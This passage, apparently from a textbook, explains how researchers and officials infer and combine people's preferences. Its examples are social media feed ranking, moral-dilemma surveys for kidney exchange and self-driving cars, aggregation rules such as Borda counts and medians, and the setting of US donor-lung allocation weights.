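Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones in the chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that measured only time spent would not have noticed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

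Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study of broader values. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and then scored the posts in their feeds on the same values. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty that person had rated. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would see fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer attacks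 on Democrats, but about the same share of attacks on Republicans.

Many tweets had tied because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". The researchers then tried breaking the ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced the hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. But the tie-breaking rule was based on the researchers' idea of a good feed, and no user had asked for it.

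The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm. A larger pool might have included civil opponents whom people wanted to read. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

### Anchoring value to rare feedback

Platforms can't ask about every post, and they receive few explicit ratings compared with clicks. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a rare, clear signal to interpret the common ones. They studied notifications in which Twitter recommends a tweet. They treated whether the user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable $V$, and set out to estimate

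$$P(V=1\mid \text{everything the user did}).$$

One behaviour, the anchor, connects $V$ to the other behaviours. The anchor here is pressing the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

As a simplified example, suppose half of all notifications are unwanted, and users press the button on 5% of all notifications. Since they never press it on wanted ones, they must press it on 10% of unwanted ones. Now suppose they press it on only 1% of the notifications they reply to. If unwanted notifications in this group also have a 10% chance of a press, then a tenth of the group is unwanted. A reply therefore indicates a 90% chance that the user valued the notification, a weight calculated from the data instead of chosen by hand.

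The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, pressing the button is evidence about value.
- Pressing it does not affect the other behaviours. This is plausible because it is usually the last thing a user does with a notification.
- A press is equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened the notification first.

The designers also have to supply some numbers. Milli, Belli and Hardt set the overall share of valued notifications at half, which mostly affects the scale of the results. They assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They call this step heuristic and warn that an algorithm built to attract clicks may have raised clicks without raising value.

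Using three days of data, the researchers estimated a 65% chance that a user values a notification after clicking on it, 77% after watching a video and 93% after replying. An earlier version of the model put the figure for a click at 32%, which would make clicking a sign of dislike. That version ignored the fact that people often open a notification before deciding they don't want it. Correcting this made sense, but the researchers noticed the problem because the results looked wrong to them. The final version's agreement with their expectations is therefore only weak evidence that it measures value. They suggest other tests, such as whether the estimates predict what users say in surveys.

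The figure for replies is especially doubtful. The method assumes that, among unwanted notifications opened in the same way, users press the button equally often whether or not they reply. But someone who writes an angry reply may not bother to press the button. The method would then count angry replies as signs of value, which is one of the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

The anchor also depends on people believing the button works. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports complaints that TikTok keeps showing people the kinds of video they have marked "not interested". Users who conclude the button does nothing have little reason to press it, and their not pressing it would then look like satisfaction.

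### Experiments that change the feed

Surveys about single posts can't show how months of a different feed would affect people. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored a chronological feed, found no effect on political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties did not change.

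Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect because, according to the University of St.Gallen, people kept following accounts they had started to follow while it was on. A list of followed accounts therefore partly reflects past rankings, which makes it weaker evidence of what someone would have chosen independently. The chronological feed in the Twitter audit has the same problem.

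Other experiments gave the feed a new objective. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) proposed turning social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into an objective for a feed to minimise. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tried this on X with a browser extension that moved posts expressing such attitudes up or down in people's own feeds. Showing people fewer of these posts for about a week made their feelings towards the opposing party about 2 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100.

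The largest test so far covered Facebook, Reddit and X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 presidential election. One alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and ranked insults and outrage lower. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. They measured polarisation partly by the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. On average, the five alternatives reduced this gap by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In recent decades, the gap has grown by about that much every two and a half years.

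Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's normal feed was apparently not maximising the time these people spent there. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the feed that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The feed that raised compassionate posts and lowered insults reduced polarisation without a significant loss in experience.

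These effects are small, and the evidence for the drop in polarisation is modest. The drop was significant only at the usual 5% level in a study with ten main outcomes, and the study detected no effect on well-being or support for political violence. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Changing the feed for everyone might also change what people post, which an experiment on scattered individuals can't measure.

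The researchers chose the aim of reducing polarisation themselves. They did not infer it from what users clicked or which posts users wanted to see, and two of the feeds that served it made users' experiences worse. Someone who thinks the other party deserves hostility could accept every result and still object to the aim. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise serious ethical and political questions, and say their goal is to make conflict constructive, not to remove it. That goal needs its own defence, such as the value of living in a country where opponents can still govern together.

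### How far to trust the answers

People's answers about what they value can be wrong, just as their clicks can, although the case for asking is that answers are more considered. Someone may ask for more long documentaries because she would like to be a person who watches them, and then never play one. She can ask without giving up the hour it would take to watch. She may also reject a report on a distant war because it is upsetting, without thinking about how little she would know if every such report disappeared. Other answers are careless. Milli and colleagues asked each person about some twenty tweets and excluded participants who failed attention checks, but they could not rule out fatigue.

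Companies face these problems on a larger scale. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) think that surveys and similar signals have much unrealised potential, but name the quantity and quality of the data as significant obstacles. Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarises a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms.

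Reflection does not always make people more open-minded. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues in which engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. In the Twitter audit, however, stated preferences favoured people's own political side. Some people may have thought carefully about their opponents and decided they would rather not hear from them.

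People also sometimes put more thought into what they do than into what they say. Saving an article and coming back to it a week later takes more thought than a quick "no" under a tweet. A designer whose premise is that a feed should show what people would endorse on reflection has reason to prefer the saved article to the "no". One who thinks people are entitled to have their explicit instructions followed should obey the "no", however little thought went into it. Both designers have the same data, and they need a premise of this kind to treat either the click or the answer as authoritative.

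A company can still learn from disagreements between what users do and what they say they value. It could find users who often reply to angry political posts but say they don't want them. It could then show each of these users a summary of a week's viewing, offer a setting that reduces such posts, and ask a month later whether they want to keep it. Someone who keeps the setting has probably thought about the choice, but she has been asked only what she wants in her own feed, not the moral question of whether the platform should spread attacks on other people because she enjoys reading them.

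## Asking people for moral judgements and combining the answers

To find out how people think a system should treat others, researchers usually describe a dilemma with two options and ask which is right. They then need a statistical model to turn the answers into weights and an aggregation rule to combine many people's judgements into one objective. In organ allocation, for example, the choice of model or rule can change who gets an organ, even if everyone's answers stay the same.

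### From paired comparisons to weights

Few people could say how many extra years of life a dependent child should be worth in a transplant decision, but most can choose between two particular patients. A choice of this kind is a paired comparison. Researchers often analyse a set of them with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option $i$ a positive score $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ chosen over }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

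*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patients. Of 100 people, 63 choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. With a's score fixed at 1, the best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. The model predicts 64, 71 and 59 for the same comparisons. The predictions are close but not exact because two adjustable scores have to fit three percentages.

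Researchers can also estimate a weight $\beta_f$ for each feature $f$ of a patient:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sum_f \beta_f\,(A_f-B_f).$$

Suppose someone's answers fit a weight of 0.5 for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of life gained, so one dependent counts as much as five years. Patient A has two more dependents than patient B but would gain ten fewer years. A's score minus B's is $0.5\times2-0.1\times10=0$, so the model predicts that this person is equally likely to choose either patient. This is the noisy-choice model from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to judgements about other people.

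### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible with them. A kidney exchange arranges swaps, in which one patient's donor gives to another patient and that patient's donor gives to the first. Software looks for the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants. Freedman and colleagues used public judgements to choose between combinations that produce the same number.

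The researchers first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk to name four characteristics that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most common suggestions for inclusion were age (80 answers), behaviour that affects health (53) and general health (44). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. The researchers combined these three characteristics into eight patient profiles, and another 289 workers judged all 28 possible pairs.

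| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other illness | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
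| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. It does not mean that saving the first is as important as saving four patients like the second. If two patients differed only in that one would live a month longer, nearly everyone might choose that one, and the model would produce a very large ratio from a small moral difference.

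Freedman and colleagues recognised this problem. They had never asked anyone whether to save one patient or two, so they did not let the scores affect the number of transplants. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then looks for the combination with the highest total score among those that reach it. In simulations, it matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores, but with them it matched the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring one. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match, such as those with blood type O.

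The researchers then kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed. For breaking ties, the order of the profiles matters much more than the differences between their scores, so the method can still be used when the exact meaning of the scores is doubtful. The researchers regard the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend these weights for a real exchange.

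### Votes on car crashes and donated food

The Moral Machine is a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do if its brakes fail and every option kills someone. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The victims could be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. There were 20 kinds of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the experiment's creators, said its original purpose was purely descriptive.

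Awad and several colleagues soon found another use for the answers. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people to build a system that chooses between such options. It has four steps:

1. Collect paired comparisons from each voter.
2. Estimate how much weight each voter gives to each feature.
3. Average the weights over all voters.
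4. In a new dilemma, use the average weights to score the options and choose the highest.

The researchers averaged the voters' models in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run a million of them. To test the averaged model, they sampled individual voters' models and combined their rankings with a Borda count, the points-based voting rule described earlier. The averaged model picked the same winner as the Borda count in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

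This shows that averaging loses little information about the individual models, but not how well those models represent the voters, who had answered only about 14 questions each. In a simulation with ten features, models built from 30 answers per simulated voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. With 100 answers per voter, they did so 92.4% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. They add that later work improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights.

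WeBuildAI, a project by Lee and colleagues (2019), applied the same approach to the daily decisions of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that has to choose which of hundreds of organisations will receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models fitted to their answers predicted roughly 90% of their choices. These voters knew the subject far better than most visitors to a website, but with so few voters, it matters more who they are. If drivers want short trips and food pantries want priority for the poorest districts, the result depends on how many votes each group has, which the comparisons cannot determine.

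### Delphi and the descriptive defence

Delphi is a language model that handles moral questions without a fixed list of features. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, collected from online workers. A user types a short description and receives a verdict. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples held back from training, it gave the workers' answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period.

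Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as a descriptive model, which predicts people's moral judgements rather than prescribing what is right. They compare it to a method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in the moral judgements of many people. Rawls later added constraints from a theory of justice, so that the theory and common opinion can correct each other. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step that supplies only the part based on opinion, and acknowledge that it shows biases and inconsistencies.

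This defence is a good answer to anyone who treats the 92.8% as a measure of moral truth. It is harder to reconcile with the paper's description of the training data as a "moral textbook" and its references to teaching machines a moral sense. Verdicts such as "It's wrong" also look like moral advice to people who have not read the paper, and the public demonstration received more than four million queries.

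The defence also fails when Delphi is built into another system. Jiang and colleagues mention later projects that used it to steer game-playing agents towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue. If an agent avoids whatever Delphi labels wrong, the crowd's opinion is part of its objective, and its designers need a bridge premise to justify that, even if Delphi's developers did not need one.

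### Whether people repeat their own judgements

All of these projects treat a person's answers as evidence of a fairly stable view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order.

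In their second and larger experiment, 52 people gave their own usual answer to easy cases about 99% of the time. For three cases on which the participants disagreed with one another, they gave their usual answer between 86% and 88% of the time. Only five people answered all six cases the same way every time. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time ($2\times0.14\times0.86$), so a survey that asks once can easily record the less usual answer.

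Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, and when the software asked them to confirm a choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time. Their answers varied most when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible comparisons. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even models fitted to a fixed rule agreed on just 89.3%.

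Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the case, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average. Models were worse at predicting the answers of people who were less consistent, and the errors grew over time. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers ask whether a system should follow the earlier judgement, the later one or neither when someone's view changes. They would ignore changes caused by tiredness and respect those caused by reflection, but it is often impossible to tell which is which from the choices alone. For example, someone who stops considering obesity may have decided that doing so is unfair, or may have wanted to finish sooner.

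Interviews can distinguish them better. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans to explain their choices. Four changed their minds during the conversation, and six said they were unsure, some because they wanted to know more about the patients. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum represents badly. For example, several thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A model with one weight for waiting time would give the same weight to an increase from one year to three as to an increase from five to seven.

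People could also agree on a feature for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. The two groups might have given identical answers to the comparisons, but if doctors found that past drinking had no effect on transplants, only the first group would have reason to drop the feature.

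In these studies, members of the public judged imaginary patients, so the results do not show how consistent a transplant surgeon would be. They do suggest an inexpensive check for any survey of this kind, which is to repeat some questions on another day, show people where their answers conflict, and ask which answer they stand by and why.

### Asking about results instead of patients

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that people should not be asked to compare patients, because that makes them design the allocation mechanism when they care about what the whole system achieves. In their heart allocation survey, which uses the six objectives mentioned earlier, people instead compare the overall results of two hypothetical policies. Software then searches for a policy that produces the results people prefer.

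Each question in the survey depends on the previous answers. Suppose there are two objectives, survival with weight $w$ and fairness with weight $1-w$. The first question offers 0.4 more survival or 0.4 more fairness. Someone who chooses survival must have a $w$ above 0.5. The next question offers 0.1 more survival or 0.3 more fairness, and anyone who still chooses survival must have a $w$ above 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow $w$ to within 0.01. The geometry is harder with more objectives, and the real survey took about 40 questions per person.

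But the most informative questions soon become close calls for the person answering, because they are the ones on which the remaining weights disagree. Boerstler and colleagues found that people are least consistent on close calls, and in the simple version above, one early wrong answer would permanently exclude the true weight. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for a margin of error in the answers and report that in simulations with noisy answers, their method made 30% less error than a leading alternative.

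They also assume that a person's view is a weighted sum. They prove that without some restriction like this, finding the best option for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. To test the assumption, they gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations. None of the models predicted people's choices more accurately than the weighted sums did. This is consistent with the interviews, because someone who applies a five-year threshold to individual patients may still weigh average survival against average fairness in a simple way.

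Current American heart policy achieves 66% of what a planner with perfect hindsight could have achieved, measured by the participants' combined weights, and the new policy achieves 95%. These figures are good evidence that the software can pursue a stated objective, but not that the objective is right, because the same weights define both the objective and the score.

### How the aggregation rule can decide

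Suppose three people weigh urgency against benefit in choosing between two patients. They give urgency weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and give benefit the remainder. Patient A scores 9 for urgency and 3 for benefit, and patient B scores 3 and 7. A comes first when

$$9w+3(1-w)>3w+7(1-w),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w>0.4.$$

A gets the organ if the system uses the mean of the three weights, which is 0.47, but B gets it if the system uses the median, which is 0.3. Everyone agrees about the patients' condition and nobody has changed their mind, so the difference comes from the rule for combining the weights.

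The mean reflects how far the third person's view is from the others', whereas the median would be the same if that person had said 0.31. But under the mean, people can gain by exaggerating. If the second person claims a weight of 0 instead of 0.3, the mean falls to 0.37 and B wins, as that person wanted. Exaggerating in this way doesn't help anyone under the median. With three or more objectives, however, the medians of the separate weights may not add up to 1, so they may need adjusting.

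Voting on whole options does not avoid the difficulty. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options. Half the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. In a Borda count, first place earns 4 points, second place 3, and so on down to 0. For each pair of voters, one from each half, x gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and y gets 1 + 4 = 5, so x wins. Without u and v, which every voter ranked below x, first place earns 2 points, so x gets 2 + 0 = 2 and y gets 1 + 2 = 3. Then y wins, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y.

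In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, we might want a rule that always produces a consistent overall ranking, places x above y whenever everyone does, and compares x with y using only people's rankings of those two. Arrow showed that any rule with all three properties makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. A designer who wants to avoid a dictator therefore has to give up at least one of these properties, and the Borda count gives up the third.

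Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their system avoids such reversals. In their model, any voting rule that treats voters and options equally, and never penalises an option for gaining support, accepts the option with the highest average score. The choice of voting rule then hardly matters, but only because the third step has already combined the voters by taking the mean of their weights. Taking the mean also gives people who answer inconsistently less influence than people who answer consistently, because the model assumes the same amount of random noise for everyone and so fits inconsistent answers with smaller weights.

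Developers of language models also combine judgements, often without choosing a rule for doing so. They commonly ask people which of two responses is better, fit a single score to all the answers, and train the model to produce responses with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when people differ in ways the score cannot take into account, this procedure implicitly ranks responses by a Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if people compare every pair equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B gets the highest score. The paper proposes estimating a range of scores for each response, which lets a developer see where people disagree.

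The same reasoning applies to Freedman and colleagues' kidney scores. Every participant judged every pair, so the Bradley–Terry model necessarily ranks the profiles by how often participants chose them, which is the Borda order.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should deliberately choose how to combine conflicting judgements. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, have long examined which rules reward lying, ignore minorities or change their result when an option disappears. Developers can use this work to choose a rule whose faults are tolerable for their purpose. The theory can't determine which faults a developer should accept. A hospital that expects lobbying may care most about preventing exaggeration, while a charity with a few trusted voters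 may care more about giving minorities some influence.

An earlier paper by Conitzer and others, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote, gives a more ambitious reason for aggregation: combining many people's views might produce a morally better system than using any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose there is a right answer, and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because they share a prejudice, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. The argument supports aggregation when errors are independent and people are more often right than wrong. These conditions are difficult to check for moral questions.

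### Prejudice, context and what the dilemmas leave out

Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient profiles. Most of their respondents thought race was an unacceptable reason to give someone priority, and software cannot learn a direct racial preference from comparisons that never mention race. But leaving it out is also an ethical decision, and it has drawbacks. Other features can carry similar information, as when the program at St George's inferred race from names and birthplaces. One of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees was wary of counting obesity because it can reflect a patient's social and economic circumstances.

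Omitting race also prevents people from expressing some legitimate views. American kidney policy aims partly to reduce racial disparities, and a respondent who shares that aim cannot show it by choosing between two patients whose race is unknown. A survey about the results of whole policies can include these disparities without asking anyone to prefer a patient of a particular race. Designers who leave a feature out of the dilemmas can still record it separately and check how the finished system affects different groups.

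Majorities may be prejudiced even about the features that remain. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the main objections to public input, along with irrelevant influences on people's answers and a lack of information. Noothigattu and colleagues limit the danger by using the vote only when the law does not settle what the car should do. Putting the law first is sensible, but it protects people only where a law already exists, and someone must still decide which questions are fit for a vote.

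Better information partly answers the third objection. Freedman and colleagues think people who set real weights should be able to ask an expert, for instance, about the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. Awad and colleagues cite the philosopher John Dewey, who was optimistic about what the public can contribute when communication about political issues is clear. But more facts would not have been enough to fix the Moral Machine's dilemmas, which present every death as certain, whereas a real car has to handle probabilities and degrees of injury. Someone who would spare a child over an adult when one of them must die has not said whether a car should add a 1% risk to one to remove a 2% risk from the other.

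### The German rule on personal features

In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving took the opposite approach to the Moral Machine. The commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Many of the Moral Machine's dilemmas had asked people to make these distinctions by choosing between old and young people, men and women, or fit and large people.

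A system that obeyed the German rule would have to give every human character the same weight, even if millions of people had answered otherwise. The justification doesn't depend on majority opinion, because if everyone has an equal claim to protection, a majority has no authority to give the elderly less. Someone who would save a child first can reply that the child stands to lose more years of life, so the rule is one position in a real moral dispute.

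The rule is much less definite about the remaining choices. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also says that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Awad and colleagues quote a separate article on the guidelines, which explains that software cannot unconditionally save the driver, but cannot put the driver's wellbeing last either. They find this vagueness understandable, since every member of the commission would have had to defend the result, and they propose using public answers to help write principles for such conflicts. Until someone settles these conflicts, manufacturers have to choose how much risk to move from a passenger to a pedestrian, and may do so without telling either.

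## Setting the weights for donor lungs in the United States

Freedman and colleagues offered their kidney scores only as a proof of concept. For donor lungs, American officials have set weights that determine who is offered a transplant. They chose the weights after studying both past rankings and people's stated priorities.

### The old rule and its limits

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing organs from deceased donors in the United States. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit, ran the network under a federal contract while officials were designing the new lung system. When a donor's lungs become available, software produces a "match run", a ranked list of patients. The first patient gets the first offer, and if that patient or the transplant team declines, the offer passes to the second.

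Until March 2023, the software sorted patients into 36 ordered classes before comparing how ill they were. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes how these classes combined distance, age and blood type. Distance was divided into six zones around the donor's hospital, the first reaching 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometres) and the last beginning at 2,500. Within each class, the software ranked patients aged 12 or over by their Lung Allocation Score (LAS), which ran from 0 to 100. The LAS combined how long a patient could expect to live during the next year without a transplant, which counted double, and how long they could expect to live during the first year after one.

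Patients in a lower class could not move up, however ill they were. A patient 251 nautical miles away with an LAS of 90, who might soon die, ranked below a patient 249 nautical miles away with an LAS of 30. At the same distance, a patient with the donor's blood type always ranked above one with a different but compatible type.

In December 2018, OPTN's board adopted a plan called continuous distribution, which would replace classes with a single composite score for each patient. Lungs came first, partly because the LAS was already a formula. Alcorn (2020), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, divides the work into two tasks. OPTN's lung committee had to build a rating scale for each factor, for example to convert expected survival into points, and decide how much weight each factor should have. Alcorn expected clinical data to supply most of the scales, but says the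 weights also require value judgements.

### What the old rankings implied

The committee first wanted to know what weights the old rule implied. Stewart and colleagues used 6,466 match runs from 2018, which ranked patients for lungs from 5,913 adult donors. The average run listed 402 patients, so the data contained about 2.6 million ranked positions. A separate analysis covered donors under 18.

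They used rank-ordered logistic regression, the method that Björkegren and colleagues applied to PROGRESA's list of households, to find the weights that make the observed order most probable. Unlike Björkegren and colleagues, they did not try to separate how much each person would benefit from how much their benefit counted. For adult donors, the estimated score was

$$v = 0.040\,L - 0.007\,D + 1.008\,B - 1.601\,C,$$

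where $L$ is the patient's LAS and $D$ is the distance in nautical miles between the donor's hospital and the patient's. $B$ is 1 if the blood types are identical and −1 if not, and $C$ is 1 for a child under 12 and 0 for anyone else.

The formula sets how much of one factor makes up for a given amount of another. Twenty-five points of LAS are worth 1 unit of score, the same as being 143 nautical miles closer. An identical blood type counts as much as being 288 nautical miles closer.

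To compare the factors' influence, Stewart and colleagues multiplied each weight by that factor's range in the data. Distances ran from 0 to 4,415 miles, so distance could change the score by up to 30.9. The LAS could change it by up to 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance therefore accounted for 81% of the total possible change. According to UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, many people were shocked because nobody had quantified distance's influence before.

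However, the 81% depends heavily on the extreme distances. A lung does not last long enough outside the body for a journey of 4,415 miles to be practical. If the furthest patient were 1,000 miles away, the same weights would give distance about 48% of the total. At 500 miles, distance would have 32%, slightly less than the LAS's share. The exchange rates avoid this problem because they do not depend on how far away the furthest patient is.

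Even the exchange rates are averages of a rule that never traded distance against illness. Under the old rule, distance had no effect on the ranking within a zone but overrode everything else between zones. If two patients have the donor's blood type, and one has an LAS of 50 and is 200 miles away while the other has an LAS of 90 and is 251 miles away, the formula gives them scores of 1.608 and 2.851. It therefore ranks the sicker patient first, whereas the old rule always ranked the closer patient first.

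In most studies of past decisions, the random part of the model allows for officials' mistakes. Here a computer had followed the rule exactly, so the random part measures how far a weighted sum departs from the rule. Across 2,359 match runs, the formula's ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.80 with the real one, so it put about 90% of pairs of patients in the same order. The formula summarized the rule's rankings well, but Stewart and colleagues warn that the policymakers may not have intended the priorities it implies.

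### Asking people to compare goals

The next step was to ask people what the priorities should be, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare goals two at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose someone says that urgency counts twice as much as survival after the transplant, and that survival counts three times as much as proximity. The ratio is then 6 to 3 to 1. Dividing by the total of 10 gives weights of 0.6 for urgency, 0.3 for survival and 0.1 for proximity.

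These answers imply that urgency counts six times as much as proximity. If the same person says four times when asked directly, no set of weights fits all three answers. The method then finds a compromise, in this case weights of about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. The extra questions help show how consistent people's answers are.

In 2020, 196 people completed the lung exercise. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included recipients' families. The participants were volunteers, and Alcorn warns the committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion survey. The six goals make 15 pairs to compare, but people who finished in one session took eight minutes on average.

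The groups disagreed in ways that reflected their work. Only staff at transplant hospitals put urgency first. Staff at the organisations that recover organs from donors cared more than the other groups about efficient placement. They also put access for former living donors first, while every other group put it last or second to last. Every group wanted survival after the transplant to count for more than it did in the LAS, where it had a third of the weight. Members of the public gave it 64%, and transplant hospital staff gave it 44%.

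The table compares the priorities implied by the old rule with those from the exercise, which the committee's members also completed. The last column gives the weights that OPTN eventually adopted.

| Factor | Old rule | Community | Committee | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Biological difficulty of finding a match | 5% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
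| Former living donor | none | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Proximity and efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The community figures are averages that give each group equal weight, so that the many hospital professionals do not dominate. This weighting is itself a choice of aggregation rule. The committee's published figures add up to only 91%, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The row for age also does not show that the direction of priority was reversed. For lungs from adult donors, the old 4% favoured patients aged 12 or over, whereas people in the exercise were weighing priority for anyone under 18.

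The participants compared goals described in words, such as treating the sickest patients first, rather than definite amounts, such as thirty more days of life against a flight of 500 miles. The meaning of a weight depends on the range it covers, as with the miles in the heart-allocation survey. The answers are good evidence that hardly anyone wanted distance to dominate, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

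### Simulating the options

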